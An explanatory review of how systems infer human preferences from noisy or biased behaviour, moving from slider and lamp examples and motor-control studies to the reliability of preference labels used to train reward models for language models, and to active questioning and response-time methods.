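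Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's biases using only weak assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and that either the person is close to optimal or the system knows the goal in some of the tasks. A neural network then learned how simulated people with various biases planned routes across a grid. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned inaccurately, which lowered performance far more than learning the bias raised it. A slightly wrong model of rationality that planned exactly did better overall. Better networks could change that result, but they would still need the assumptions.

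Even an inexact assumption can be useful. If the settings average 55 and we assume only that the person's systematic error is no more than 5 points in either direction, theta lies between 50 and 60. A system that sets the slider to 55 then has an excess cost of at most 0.25 units, a quarter of the average excess cost from the person's own random errors.

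## Can variability itself reveal what a person wants?

Perfectly consistent choices between two options show only which one a person prefers, not how strongly. For example, two people might both prefer a lamp at a brightness of 50 to one at 80, but the first would hardly mind the brighter lamp, while the second can't stand it. If neither ever makes a mistake, both will choose 50 every time, and their choices will never show this difference.

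Now suppose both people make mistakes in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The first picks 50 in 75 percent of cases and the second in 95 percent. The gap between the options is the logarithm of the odds, so it is 1.10 for the first person and 2.94 for the second. If β is the same for both, the system can infer that the second person cares roughly 2.7 times as much, which it could not have learned from people who never erred.

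More noise helps only up to a point. Someone who chooses almost at random reveals little, as does someone who almost never errs. The table shows the typical error in the estimated gap after 1,000 choices, if the model is correct.

| How often the person picks the better option | True gap | Typical error, as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 32% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 6.6% |
| 92% | 2.44 | 4.8% |
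| 99% | 4.60 | 6.9% |
| 100% | No finite value | No finite estimate |

Noise can also help locate the optimum. In the earlier example, the person with a theta of 60 picks a slider fixed at 50 over one fixed at 90 84 percent of the time. A system that knows the size and shape of this noise can infer from that rate that theta is 10 points below the midpoint of 70. After 100 answers to that one question, its typical error is 1.5 points. A perfectly consistent person would pick 50 every time, which would show only that theta is below 70.

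But this advantage disappears if the system can choose its questions. With a consistent person, each answer can halve the range of possible thetas, so seven answers are enough to find theta to within half a point. With the noisy person, the system needs over 150 answers to reduce the typical error to 1 point, even if it always asks the most informative question. Noise therefore helps most when the system has to learn from whatever choices come up.

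All of this depends on people making more mistakes when they care less about the difference between the options. The frequencies mean something else if a person sometimes answers without paying attention, or varies their choices because they like variety.

### Decisions with uncertain outcomes

A person who never errs can still reveal how strongly they care about something if they have to decide without knowing what will happen. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor could mistakenly treat someone who doesn't need it or fail to treat someone who does. The system has to infer how bad the doctor considers one mistake compared with the other.

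If the tests were always conclusive, every doctor would treat exactly the patients who were having heart attacks, and their decisions couldn't be used to infer how they weigh a missed heart attack against an unnecessary treatment. When the tests leave some doubt, the best rule is to treat anyone whose chance of a heart attack is above a threshold that depends on this tradeoff. A doctor whose threshold is 10 percent considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

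Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can find this threshold quickly. If patients' chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, 74 decisions are enough to locate it to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, and 369 decisions are enough to locate it to within 1 point. Making the estimate five times as precise therefore takes five times as many decisions, whereas averaging noisy settings would take 25 times as many. The observer needs more decisions if few patients have a chance close to the threshold.

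Here the observer learns from variation among the patients. The doctor always makes the same decision about the same evidence, so the observer can see where the decision changes. If the doctor sometimes treated a patient below the threshold and sent home one above it, no single threshold would fit all the decisions, and the method behind the 74 and 369 would fail.

The observer also has to know each patient's true chance of a heart attack, and the doctor has to judge it correctly. A doctor who wants to treat from 15 percent upward but overestimates every risk by half will start treating at a true risk of 10 percent, and the observer can't tell this doctor from the first one.

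Some imperfect decisions still reveal the tradeoff. Suppose a doctor considers only blood pressure and heart rate but uses them as well as possible. An observer who knows this needs about as many decisions as before. If the observer doesn't know which evidence the doctor uses, they may still be able to find the tradeoff under further conditions, but the number of decisions in Laidlaw and Russell's guarantee then grows with the square of the precision.

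### When biases help

People with different objectives sometimes behave identically because the same action is best for all of them, but a bias can make them behave differently. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver merging into traffic under four possible objectives that weighted speed differently. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so a system trying to infer the objective from the driver's behavior learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if the weight on speed was high enough, and merged otherwise. This difference gave the system about half of the information it needed to identify the objective.

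They found the same effect in small artificial worlds with ten situations, two actions in each and 64 possible reward functions. Each simulated person had one of eight kinds of irrationality, including shortsightedness, excessive optimism and Boltzmann noise. For seven of the eight, at least one level of irrationality let the system learn more than it could from a perfectly rational person, given enough data.

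Chan and colleagues also prove that in some choices between two actions, a rational person reveals nothing about which of many reward functions they have, while the choice probabilities of a person with Boltzmann noise identify it exactly. But this requires knowing the exact probabilities, which would take unlimited data to measure. The other seven kinds of irrationality are systematic, so they help by making people with different objectives act differently, not by making one person's behavior vary between trials.

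In all of these comparisons, the system had an accurate model of how the simulated person erred. When it instead treated systematically biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than its initial assumptions. For example, a shortsighted person may head for a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. Under the Boltzmann model, this is evidence that they value the small reward nearly as much as the larger one. Including the right type of bias in the model often helped, even when its exact strength was unknown.

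Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act shortsightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. This might make sense during a short training session, but in everyday use, acting shortsightedly can leave the person worse off. For example, designers should not want more drivers to leave the road, even though doing so reveals something about what a driver wants.

### Which errors people correct

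Movement gives a system another kind of evidence, because people don't correct all their errors equally. In *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, Todorov and Jordan (2002) ask how people reach their goals reliably when their movements rarely repeat in detail. They show that when movements are uncertain, the best strategy is to correct a deviation only if it interferes with the goal. Correcting other deviations would take effort and could add new errors, because stronger muscle commands are noisier, so the strategy lets them build up. This fits the reaching experiments by van Beers and colleagues, in which people corrected errors across a target line but not along it.

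Suppose a person has two lamps and cares only that their brightness adds up to 100. They aim for 50 on each, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points. They can then correct each lamp by half the error in the total, which makes the total exactly right but leaves each lamp varying with a standard deviation of 7.1 points. A system that observed both lamps could infer from the constant total that the person cares about it, but if it observed only one lamp, it would conclude that the person was careless.

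A Boltzmann model quantifies such differences. Suppose someone sets a lamp's brightness and warmth with standard deviations of 2 and 10 points, respectively. In this model, the variance is inversely proportional to the curvature of the loss, so with the same β for both, brightness has 25 times the curvature of warmth. If the system has to reduce the two settings by a total of 26 points, it should take 1 point from brightness and 25 from warmth.

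Estimates of curvature are rough even if the model is correct. If the true ratio is 25, 95 percent of estimates fall between about 11 and 57 after 25 settings of each kind, and between about 17 and 37 even after 100.

A wrong model is a bigger problem. The person might care equally about brightness and warmth but find the warmth control harder to set accurately. The record would look the same, and the system would again take 25 of the 26 points from warmth. For the person, this would be almost twice as bad as taking 13 points from each. Someone in a hurry may also seem not to care, because they make larger errors.

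This can easily happen with real movements. In the study where people's landing points varied mostly in depth, errors in visual planning probably caused the variation. A system that didn't account for this would infer that people cared less about depth than about the other directions.

Behavior can also vary little even where the task doesn't require consistency. In *Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory*, people learned to reach through a series of points. As they practiced, their hands settled into a stereotyped path, and the reduction in variance did not always match the demands of the task. A system that learned from practiced movements could therefore mistake a habit for a requirement of the task.

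The objective itself may also vary. Latash (2012), in *Movements that are Both Variable and Optimal*, points out that natural variability may come from a fixed cost function applied to slightly different starting positions, or from changes in the cost function. In the second case, a large variance would show that the person wants different things on different occasions, not that they don't care.

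### Building the body's noise into the inference

A system can avoid some of these mistakes by modeling the body separately from the objective. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, do this for movements such as reaching. They model a person who sees and feels their movement imperfectly, whose muscles are noisier when they work harder, and who chooses commands that minimize the expected penalty given both kinds of noise. In their reaching task, the penalty depends on the hand's distance from the target, speed and acceleration at the end of the movement, and on the person's effort.

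The method tries many weights for these parts of the cost. For each set, it calculates how the person would move, how much their movements would vary, and how likely the recorded movements would then be. The best set makes the recorded movements most likely. Because the model accounts for fast movements varying more, the method need not attribute the extra scatter to a lack of concern for accuracy.

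The person acts on their beliefs about their hand's position and speed. The observer can't see these beliefs, so the method also keeps a running estimate of them. In a simulation, it recovered the simulated person's beliefs about position, speed and acceleration fairly accurately from noisy recordings of position alone.

With 100 simulated movements, the typical error in the cost weights was 0.027 on a logarithmic scale. A version that left out signal-dependent noise had an error of 1.766, and giving that version the correct average amount of noise reduced its error only to 0.702. The system therefore needs to account for how a person's noise changes with what they do, as well as how noisy they are on average.

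This test favored the method because the simulated people followed its own model of movement. Schultheis and colleagues also applied the method to recordings of a monkey reaching for targets, and the fitted model produced movements much like the real ones. But nobody knows the monkey's true cost function, so we can't tell from this whether the weights were correct.

In both cases, the researchers treated the arm's mechanics and the characteristics of the noise as known. That is more realistic in a laboratory, where they can measure how someone moves in a separate task, than for a lamp or a new assistive device. The method could in principle estimate the noise and the cost function together, but it would then again have to separate the variation due to each.

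*Study on Human-Variability-Respecting Optimal Control Affecting Human Interaction Experience* estimates both and shows how hard this can be. The model fitted to 17 reaches by one person moved more slowly than the person did, and its peak variance was about 25 percent too low.

### Controllers that tolerate harmless variation

A system that can identify which deviations matter can correct those and leave the others alone. *Human-Variability-Respecting Optimal Control for Physical Human-Machine Interaction* (Kille, Leibold and colleagues, 2024) presents the variability-preserving controller mentioned earlier. The controller predicts the average and variance of the joint movement of person and machine, so the designer can require accuracy at the target while allowing more variation on the way. The design assumes that the person's cost function and noise are already known and do not change when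 the machine starts to help.

The 2024 tests of this idea were only in simulation. In 2026, Kille and colleagues tested a simplified version on people and analyzed data from 41 of them. Participants held a robotic arm and moved a simulated 50-kilogram mass between targets as quickly and accurately as possible. They did this without help, with a controller that kept the whole movement on a tight path, and with one that intervened less until the last third of the distance.

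| | No help | Variability-reducing controller | Variability-respecting controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak sideways variance during the movement | 1.11 cm² | 0.33 cm² | 0.65 cm² |
| Time to settle at the target | 2.64 seconds | 1.72 seconds | 1.61 seconds |
| Average distance from the target after settling | 2.35 cm | 0.69 cm | 0.60 cm |
| Usability, rated from 1 to 7 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 5.85 |
| Ease of use, rated from 1 to 7 | 3.69 | 4.92 | 5.80 |

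The two controllers did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy, but people found the variability-respecting one more usable, mainly because it was easier to use. People did not feel significantly more in control, more confident in their ability or more absorbed in the task with one controller than with the other.

Kille and colleagues attribute the difference in usability to the freedom to vary, but people may simply have preferred a device that resisted them less. For the first two-thirds of the distance, the variability-respecting controller applied less than a seventh of the other controller's damping. Testing a controller with equally light damping that held people to a fixed path would help separate the two explanations.

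The experiment also doesn't show that a machine can learn which variation is harmless. The researchers decided in advance that sideways deviations didn't matter until the hand approached the target, and used the same settings for everyone. The results show one way such learning could go wrong. The variability-reducing controller cut peak variance to less than a third of its unassisted level, although the task and instructions stayed the same. A system that inferred curvature from variance would conclude that people now cared over three times as much about staying on the path, even though the controller had kept them there.

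### Finding what a demonstration left out

A robot that learns from demonstrations can compare how much each feature varies across them. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who guides a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table. The cup stays upright in every demonstration, but its distance from a laptop varies widely. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been concentrating on the cup.

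Merker and colleagues represent this with a separate β for each feature, which measures how much attention the person paid to it. If the person ignored the laptop, their demonstrations fit every possible weight on it equally well. The robot therefore treats high variance as a reason to ask the person.

The robot first needs an estimate of how much variance to expect, because a distance and an angle vary by different amounts. Merker and colleagues simulated demonstrators who did or did not try to control each feature, and recorded the resulting variances. The robot compares the real demonstrations with these references to find the features the person most likely neglected. It then names them, for example by saying it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations. When it combines the old and new demonstrations, it gives more weight to the new ones for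 the features it asked about and to the old ones for the rest.

In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, this generally worked better than asking about random features. When the table also held irrelevant objects, such as an apple and a fork, a language model first removed them from the list. This step relies on assumptions about what people usually care about, since high variance alone couldn't be used to distinguish an irrelevant apple from a neglected laptop.

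Merker and colleagues also tested the questions on 12 people with a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved what it learned by about 2 percent of the possible range. When it asked for demonstrations without explanation, or first showed the movement it had learned, the result got worse by about the same amount. But the robot always named the correct feature, so the study did not test whether it could detect neglect from variance.

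Much of the benefit also came from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. When it weighted them all equally, the result got worse even after it had named the feature. When the researchers applied the special weights in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant.

When the robot named a feature, the participants' movements varied more in the features it had not mentioned, even though the researchers had told them that all four goals mattered and reminded them before each condition. The goals had stayed the same, so the extra variation most likely came from a shift in attention.

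## Does the same limit apply to the preference labels used to train language models?

To train a chatbot, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. People's choices, called *preference labels*, are used to train a *reward model*, which scores any answer. Training usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model and adjusts the scores until the gaps between them best explain the choices. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) covers methods in which human feedback is the only source of information about the objective. A label is therefore an observed action, like a slider setting, and it also varies.

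### How often people repeat a judgment

Few datasets include repeated judgments of the same question by the same person, so direct measurements are scarce and small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time, with 74 percent for pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59 percent where they had called it "slightly better". Some of the changes may have been to "about the same", which the scale also allowed.

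*AttuneBench* (2026) reports a lower figure for a single annotator. After some weeks, the annotator tried to reproduce their own choices from one conversation and matched 60 percent of them. The same annotator correctly predicted 64 percent of other people's choices. A result from one person and one conversation is weak evidence, but memory evidently did not help the annotator much.

The largest recent study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), used choices between hypothetical kidney patients instead of chatbot answers. Participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, and 404 people completed at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the choice involved more tradeoffs. Someone who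 does so 20 percent of the time gives the same answer on two occasions 68 percent of the time. Some of this variation was closer to drift than noise, because some participants came to consider fewer of the patients' characteristics over time.

Ratings also vary. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases where one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20 percent of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such ratings express no preference.

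They also argue that the inconsistency skews the ratings rather than adding symmetric noise. In a second dataset, where annotators rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. However, random answers could produce the same pattern. Someone who answers at random on a 100-point scale averages about 50, which pulls down the average on a prompt that careful annotators rate at 80. Either way, the choice of annotators matters, since removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts.

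### The highest score a perfect model could get

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it correctly predicts labels left out of its training data. Those labels contain errors too, so even a model that matched a person's preferences perfectly would fail to predict some of the labels.

Suppose an annotator repeats a judgment 80 percent of the time, and that errors are independent and equally likely on every pair. By the same reasoning as for the repeated lottery choices, about 11 percent of the labels are wrong, since 2 × 0.11 × 0.89 is about 0.2, the rate at which repeated judgments differ. A perfect model would match about 89 percent of the labels.

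The figure is lower if errors cluster on close calls. Suppose the annotator answers at random on 40 percent of the pairs and never errs on the rest. Repeated labels differ on half of those random answers, so the repeat rate is still 80 percent. Even a perfect model would match only half of the random answers, so it would also score 80 percent. For any mixture of easy and hard pairs with a repeat rate of R, the ceiling lies between R and ½ · (1 + √(2R − 1)).

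| Repeat rate | Ceiling if errors are equally likely on every pair | Ceiling if all errors are on toss-ups |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (one person, *AttuneBench*) | 72% | 60% |
| 68% (all pairs, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 80% | 68% |
| 74% ("much better" pairs, same study) | 85% | 74% |
| 80% (the example) | 89% | 80% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% |

Inconsistent judgments seem to cluster in the difficult comparisons. People repeated "slightly better" judgments less often than "much better" ones, and the kidney choices were least stable when they were hardest. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read the answers and found that those who went back and forth between the two at least twice were more likely to disagree with others. The real ceilings are therefore probably lower than those in the first column of the table.

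Asking a question more than twice reduces the need to guess how errors cluster. Keswani and colleagues asked each question six to ten times, so they could directly observe how often people gave their usual answer. The ceiling for those pairs is therefore 80 to 94 percent, or slightly less, because with so few repetitions even someone who answers at random will seem to have a usual answer.

The ceiling can change how good a model looks. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8 percent of the "much better" labels, while a language model asked to judge directly predicted 59.6 percent. Against a ceiling of 74 to 85 percent, 72.8 is respectable. But that ceiling is based on only 46 repeated judgments and could easily be 10 points higher or lower.

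Averaging can raise the ceiling, as it does with slider settings. If the annotator in the example labels every pair three times and the test uses the majority label, the ceiling rises from 89 to 96 percent when errors are equally likely on every pair. If the errors all fall on toss-ups, the ceiling stays at 80 percent because the annotator has no preference on those pairs. This low ceiling is fairly harmless, since a person who finds two answers equally good loses nothing by getting either.

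Systematic errors don't limit how accurately a reward model can predict preference labels. An annotator who always mistakes length for quality will judge the same pair of responses the same way every time, and a reward model that learns the same mistake can predict those judgments with 100 percent accuracy.

### When people disagree with each other

Early work found only moderate agreement between people. According to *MindTailor* (2026), a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues found 63 percent agreement when ties counted as a separate answer and 81 percent without ties. The researchers behind HH-RLHF, an early public dataset, reported agreeing with their annotators 63 percent of the time. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people relabel pairs from that dataset, and they agreed with the existing labels only 56 percent of the time.

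*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two later datasets with several annotators per pair of answers. Annotators preferred different answers in 39 percent of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where the differences were only slight. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

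Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a much higher kappa of 0.89 for 40,476 pairs in a newer dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*. But they filtered out much of the disagreement first, so the figure doesn't show how often people agree. They collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those differed widely.

Clearer instructions can also reduce disagreement. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), telling annotators to focus on major errors and look for omissions helped raise the share of comparisons without disagreement from 63 to 75 percent. But when Zhang and colleagues examined samples from their datasets by hand, they found that over 75 percent of disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt, rather than careless mistakes.

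These disagreements differ from noise within a person. Suppose 70 percent of labels favor a short answer over a long one. Everyone might prefer the short answer but pick the long one by mistake 30 percent of the time, or 70 percent of people might always want the short answer and the other 30 percent always want the long one. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model gives the same reward gap, 0.85, in both cases, and a chatbot trained to maximize that reward will always give the short answer. This suits everyone in the first case, but in the second, the same 30 percent of people get the answer they don't want every time, and collecting more labels won't change that.

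Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no method can use single, anonymous labels to tell such cases apart. Repeated labels from the same annotator make it possible. In the example, labels from two different people differ 42 percent of the time in both cases. Two labels from one person also differ 42 percent of the time if the cause is noise, but never if it is taste. Saravanan and colleagues also consider people who have no preference but must choose anyway. Identifying them requires letting annotators abstain or declare a tie.

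Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored one answer above the other by about as much when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even if the training data included every annotator's label. A model that predicts a range of rewards for each answer, instead of a single number, did better. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to filter out unreliable labels while keeping consistent differences between groups. This method recovered the right labels better than standard ones on synthetic data, but it can only preserve differences that follow the recorded backgrounds, and a preference for short answers may not follow them.

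### What label noise does to trained models

Random labeling errors do less damage than one might expect from their number. If everyone prefers one answer and 30 percent of the labels are reversed at random, that answer still wins 70 percent of the comparisons. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered a reward model's average accuracy on a standard test from 84.3 to 80.4 percent. With entirely random labels, accuracy fell to 53.2 percent, close to guessing.

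However, reversed labels can damage a reward model without lowering its accuracy much. Wu trained two sizes of reward model on HH-RLHF after reversing up to half of the labels at random. Reversing 10 percent lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But reversing 16 percent halved its average reward gap between better and worse answers, and reversing 33 percent did the same for the larger model.

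Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random answer, and with half the labels reversed they were no better than random. But the corrupted reward models' scores for their own picks kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady progress. Wu judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels, which contain errors of their own, so the results don't directly show how much of the decline in quality people would have noticed.

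Which labels were wrong mattered more than how many were wrong. Reversing the 30 percent of labels with the smallest reward gaps nearly eliminated what the models learned, while reversing the 30 percent with the largest gaps left most of it intact. This test is harsher than real annotation, because someone who can't decide between two answers picks the worse one only about half the time.

Developers can correct for random errors if they know how common they are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for direct preference optimization, a method that trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and ε is the share of reversed labels:

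corrected loss = [(1 − ε) · loss with the given label − ε · loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε).

When ε is 0.1, the two losses get weights of 1.125 and −0.125, and the effect of the reversed labels cancels out over many labels. When ε is 0.4, the weights are 3 and −2, so chance differences between labels have a much larger effect and training needs more data. At 0.5, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) derives a corrected loss for reward models too.

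These corrections can fail when the noise model is wrong, as in the earlier examples with choices between lamps. Suppose ε is 0.2 on average but people pick the better answer 95 percent of the time on easy pairs. The formula caps this rate at 80 percent, so fitting it to the data keeps widening the reward gap on those pairs without limit. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), this mismatch is common, because most robust methods assume uniform error rates while real disagreement concentrates on complex or ambiguous prompts. The paper also estimates that noise in public datasets ranges from minor to nearly 50 percent, whereas the *Guide* gives 5 to 20 percent as typical.

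*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates a separate error probability for each pair. Its method ignores a label when that probability is 50 percent and can reverse the label when the probability is higher. This makes sense if the label was a mistake, but if it came from someone with unusual tastes, the method could replace a sincere preference with the majority's.

Repeated labels would help set the error rate. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose giving annotators some pairs twice, without expert review. They calculate that on three of four datasets, even an ideal expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels to judge reliably how careful one annotator is, because so many pairs are close calls. Duplicates can reveal carelessness but not a consistent misunderstanding of the instructions.

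### Many annotators and written reasons

More than 6,400 people labeled the pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference, and each pair received only a few labels. When one person sets a lamp a hundred times, every setting is a measurement of the same theta. A hundred labels from a hundred people measure a hundred different objectives, so averaging them gives a more precise estimate of the group's preference but not of any one person's.

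The range of answers people can choose from also limits what their labels can reveal. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 language models. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, often none of them expressed traditional values, so if people wanted such an answer, their choices could not show that preference. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised the share of sets with at least one such answer from 15 to 60 percent.

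Unlike a hand movement, a preference label can come with an explanation. The annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference justified each choice in a sentence or two, and 44 percent of the comparisons in Zhang, Milli and colleagues' dataset include written reasons. These reasons could show whether someone chose an answer because it was short or because it was correct, which the choice alone does not show.

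But people may make up their reasons afterwards. In another part of Wu's study, participants chose an answer and then had to justify their choice on a new page. In 200 trials, that page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. They failed to notice 91 percent of the time. Some who didn't report the swap praised details found only in the rejected answer, while others gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Because the swap came after the choice, this doesn't show that the labels were wrong.

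## What other evidence can take a system past the limit of passive observation?

Someone who has set the slider 25 times can also say which position they want. Suppose the average of the settings has a typical error of 2 points, and this answer has a typical error of 3. The *precision* of an estimate is one divided by its variance, and the precisions of unbiased estimates add up if their errors are independent. Here the total is 1/4 + 1/9, or about 0.36, so the best combination of the two has a typical error of about 1.7 points. It would take 36 settings to do as well without the answer, so the answer adds as much precision as 11 more settings.

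The answer helps far more if the settings share a bias. Suppose the person misreads the scale by a constant amount, and the system knows only that such errors are typically 5 points in either direction. Averaging more settings can't bring the typical error below 5 points, but adding one unbiased answer with a typical error of 3 points brings it down to 2.6. This works only if the answer doesn't contain the same mistake. A person who names a number on the scale they misread will repeat the bias, so it would be better to cover the scale and ask them to compare two levels of brightness.

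### Measuring the cost

In *human-in-the-loop optimization*, a device tries a setting on a person, measures the result and uses it to choose the next setting. Researchers who tune exoskeletons often measure the energy the wearer uses. These readings don't depend on how precisely the person acts, but they have their own noise.

Suppose the system could measure the cost of a slider position with a standard deviation of 1 unit. It takes one reading 20 points above its estimate of theta and another 20 points below. If the estimate is right, the two costs are equal, and each point of error changes the difference between them by 0.8 units. A system that knows the curvature can therefore locate theta to within about 1.8 points from two readings, while passive observation would need 32 settings to do as well. Readings only 5 points to either side would leave an error of 7.1 points, because the cost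 hardly changes near the optimum. However, the wider test is harder on the person, whose excess cost is about 4 units during each reading instead of 0.25.

The measured cost may also differ from what the person cares about. Park and Collins address this by learning two models at once. One predicts measurable outcomes, such as energy use, from the device's settings. The other infers from the user's comparisons how much they value each outcome. A system that learned only which settings someone prefers would have to start again with a new device, but knowledge of the outcomes they value could carry over.

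The method assumes that choices follow the logistic curve, and it estimates β along with the preferences. In the simulations, the device carries out each setting imprecisely, the sensors make errors, and users misjudge how much they like the result. Some simulated users also adapt to the device, completing 95 percent of their adaptation by the 200th comparison, which is nearly seven hours at two minutes per comparison.

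The method chooses the next setting by predicting how each candidate would improve both models. Across 30 simulated users, it learned preferences significantly more efficiently than a method that picked whichever comparison looked most informative about the user's preferences. But the simulated preferences came from the same family of functions that the method assumes, which makes the task easier than it would be with real users.

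### Choosing the question

A comparison is most informative when the system can't predict the answer. On the slider, where the person's sense of the best position varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best comparison has its midpoint at theta. If the midpoint is 30 points from theta, the person almost always gives the same answer, and the system learns only 1/44 as much. Even the best comparison provides only 64 percent as much information as a single slider setting, so questions are most useful for things the person cannot set, such as the lamp's warmth.

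In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) apply this idea to the robot that looks for features a person neglected while demonstrating a task. Their earlier method asked for new demonstrations, but the new one shows the person two movements and asks which they prefer. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person demonstrated well and discards its conclusions about the neglected ones. A standard rule for choosing informative questions then automatically picks movements that differ in the neglected features.

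In simulation, this improved on standard active learning by up to 30.8 percent when the robot could ask only a few questions. The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on. In a study with people, the corrected starting beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together.

The explanations also change the noise model. After asking someone to focus on the distance to a laptop, the robot sets β to zero for every other feature, so it attributes the whole choice to that distance. If the two movements also differ in how upright they keep a coffee cup, and the person chooses based on the cup, the robot will draw the wrong conclusion.

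### How long a choice takes

People usually choose faster when they have a stronger preference. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that this pattern can replace assumptions about the shape of the noise.

Someone who picks A over B in 60 of 100 choices may still like B better on average. If A seemed better by 1 unit on those 60 occasions and B seemed better by 3 units on the other 40, then B is better by an average of 0.6 units. But the choices of B should then be fast, because B seemed much better whenever the person picked it.

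The test is to count how often the person chose each option in less than one second, less than two seconds and so on. If the count for A is at least as high as the count for B at every cutoff, the person likes A at least as much as B, whatever the distribution of the noise. In the example, B would have the higher count among the fastest choices, so the result would be inconclusive.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues still assume that a larger difference at the moment of choice leads to a faster decision, and that the noise averages zero. Their test therefore doesn't detect systematic error. For example, an annotator who mistakes length for quality may choose the longer answer often and quickly.

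If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank options that the person has never compared. Someone who hesitates between their favorite film and a second one, but quickly chooses the favorite over a third, probably likes the second film better than the third. The right measure is a percentile of the person's response times when they chose the favorite, rather than the average. Which percentile to use depends on how often they chose the favorite: the 25th if they chose it 80 percent of the time, and the 67th if they chose it 60 percent of the time.

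To find out how strong a preference is, a system needs a more specific model. In the *drift-diffusion model*, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one of the options, and it builds up faster when the preference is stronger. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes this as a well-supported account of how response speed relates to preference strength. Without the response times, the model predicts the same choices as the Bradley-Terry model.

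*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) derives how much precision response times add. The table applies the paper's formulas to a single repeated question and shows how many answers it takes to estimate the gap between two options to within about 10 percent.

| True gap | How often the person picks the better option | Answers needed, choices only | Answers needed, choices and times |
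|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 510 | 430 |
| 2 | 88% | 240 | 130 |
| 4 | 98% | 350 | 52 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 1,130 | 34 |

Response times add the most information about a person's preferences when the person almost never picks the worse option. There are then few mistakes to learn from, but the speed of the choices still reflects the strength of the preference. When the options are close in value, response times add little.

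These figures depend on knowing the threshold and how long the person spends on anything other than deciding. Someone comparing chatbot answers, for example, spends time reading them, and that time doesn't reflect preference. Sawarni and colleagues designed their method so that small errors in estimating this non-decision time have little effect, but they tested it only on synthetic and partly synthetic data. Response times also don't solve the problem of the two people who share a lamp, because the model still measures the strength of a preference relative to the noise in a person's thinking.

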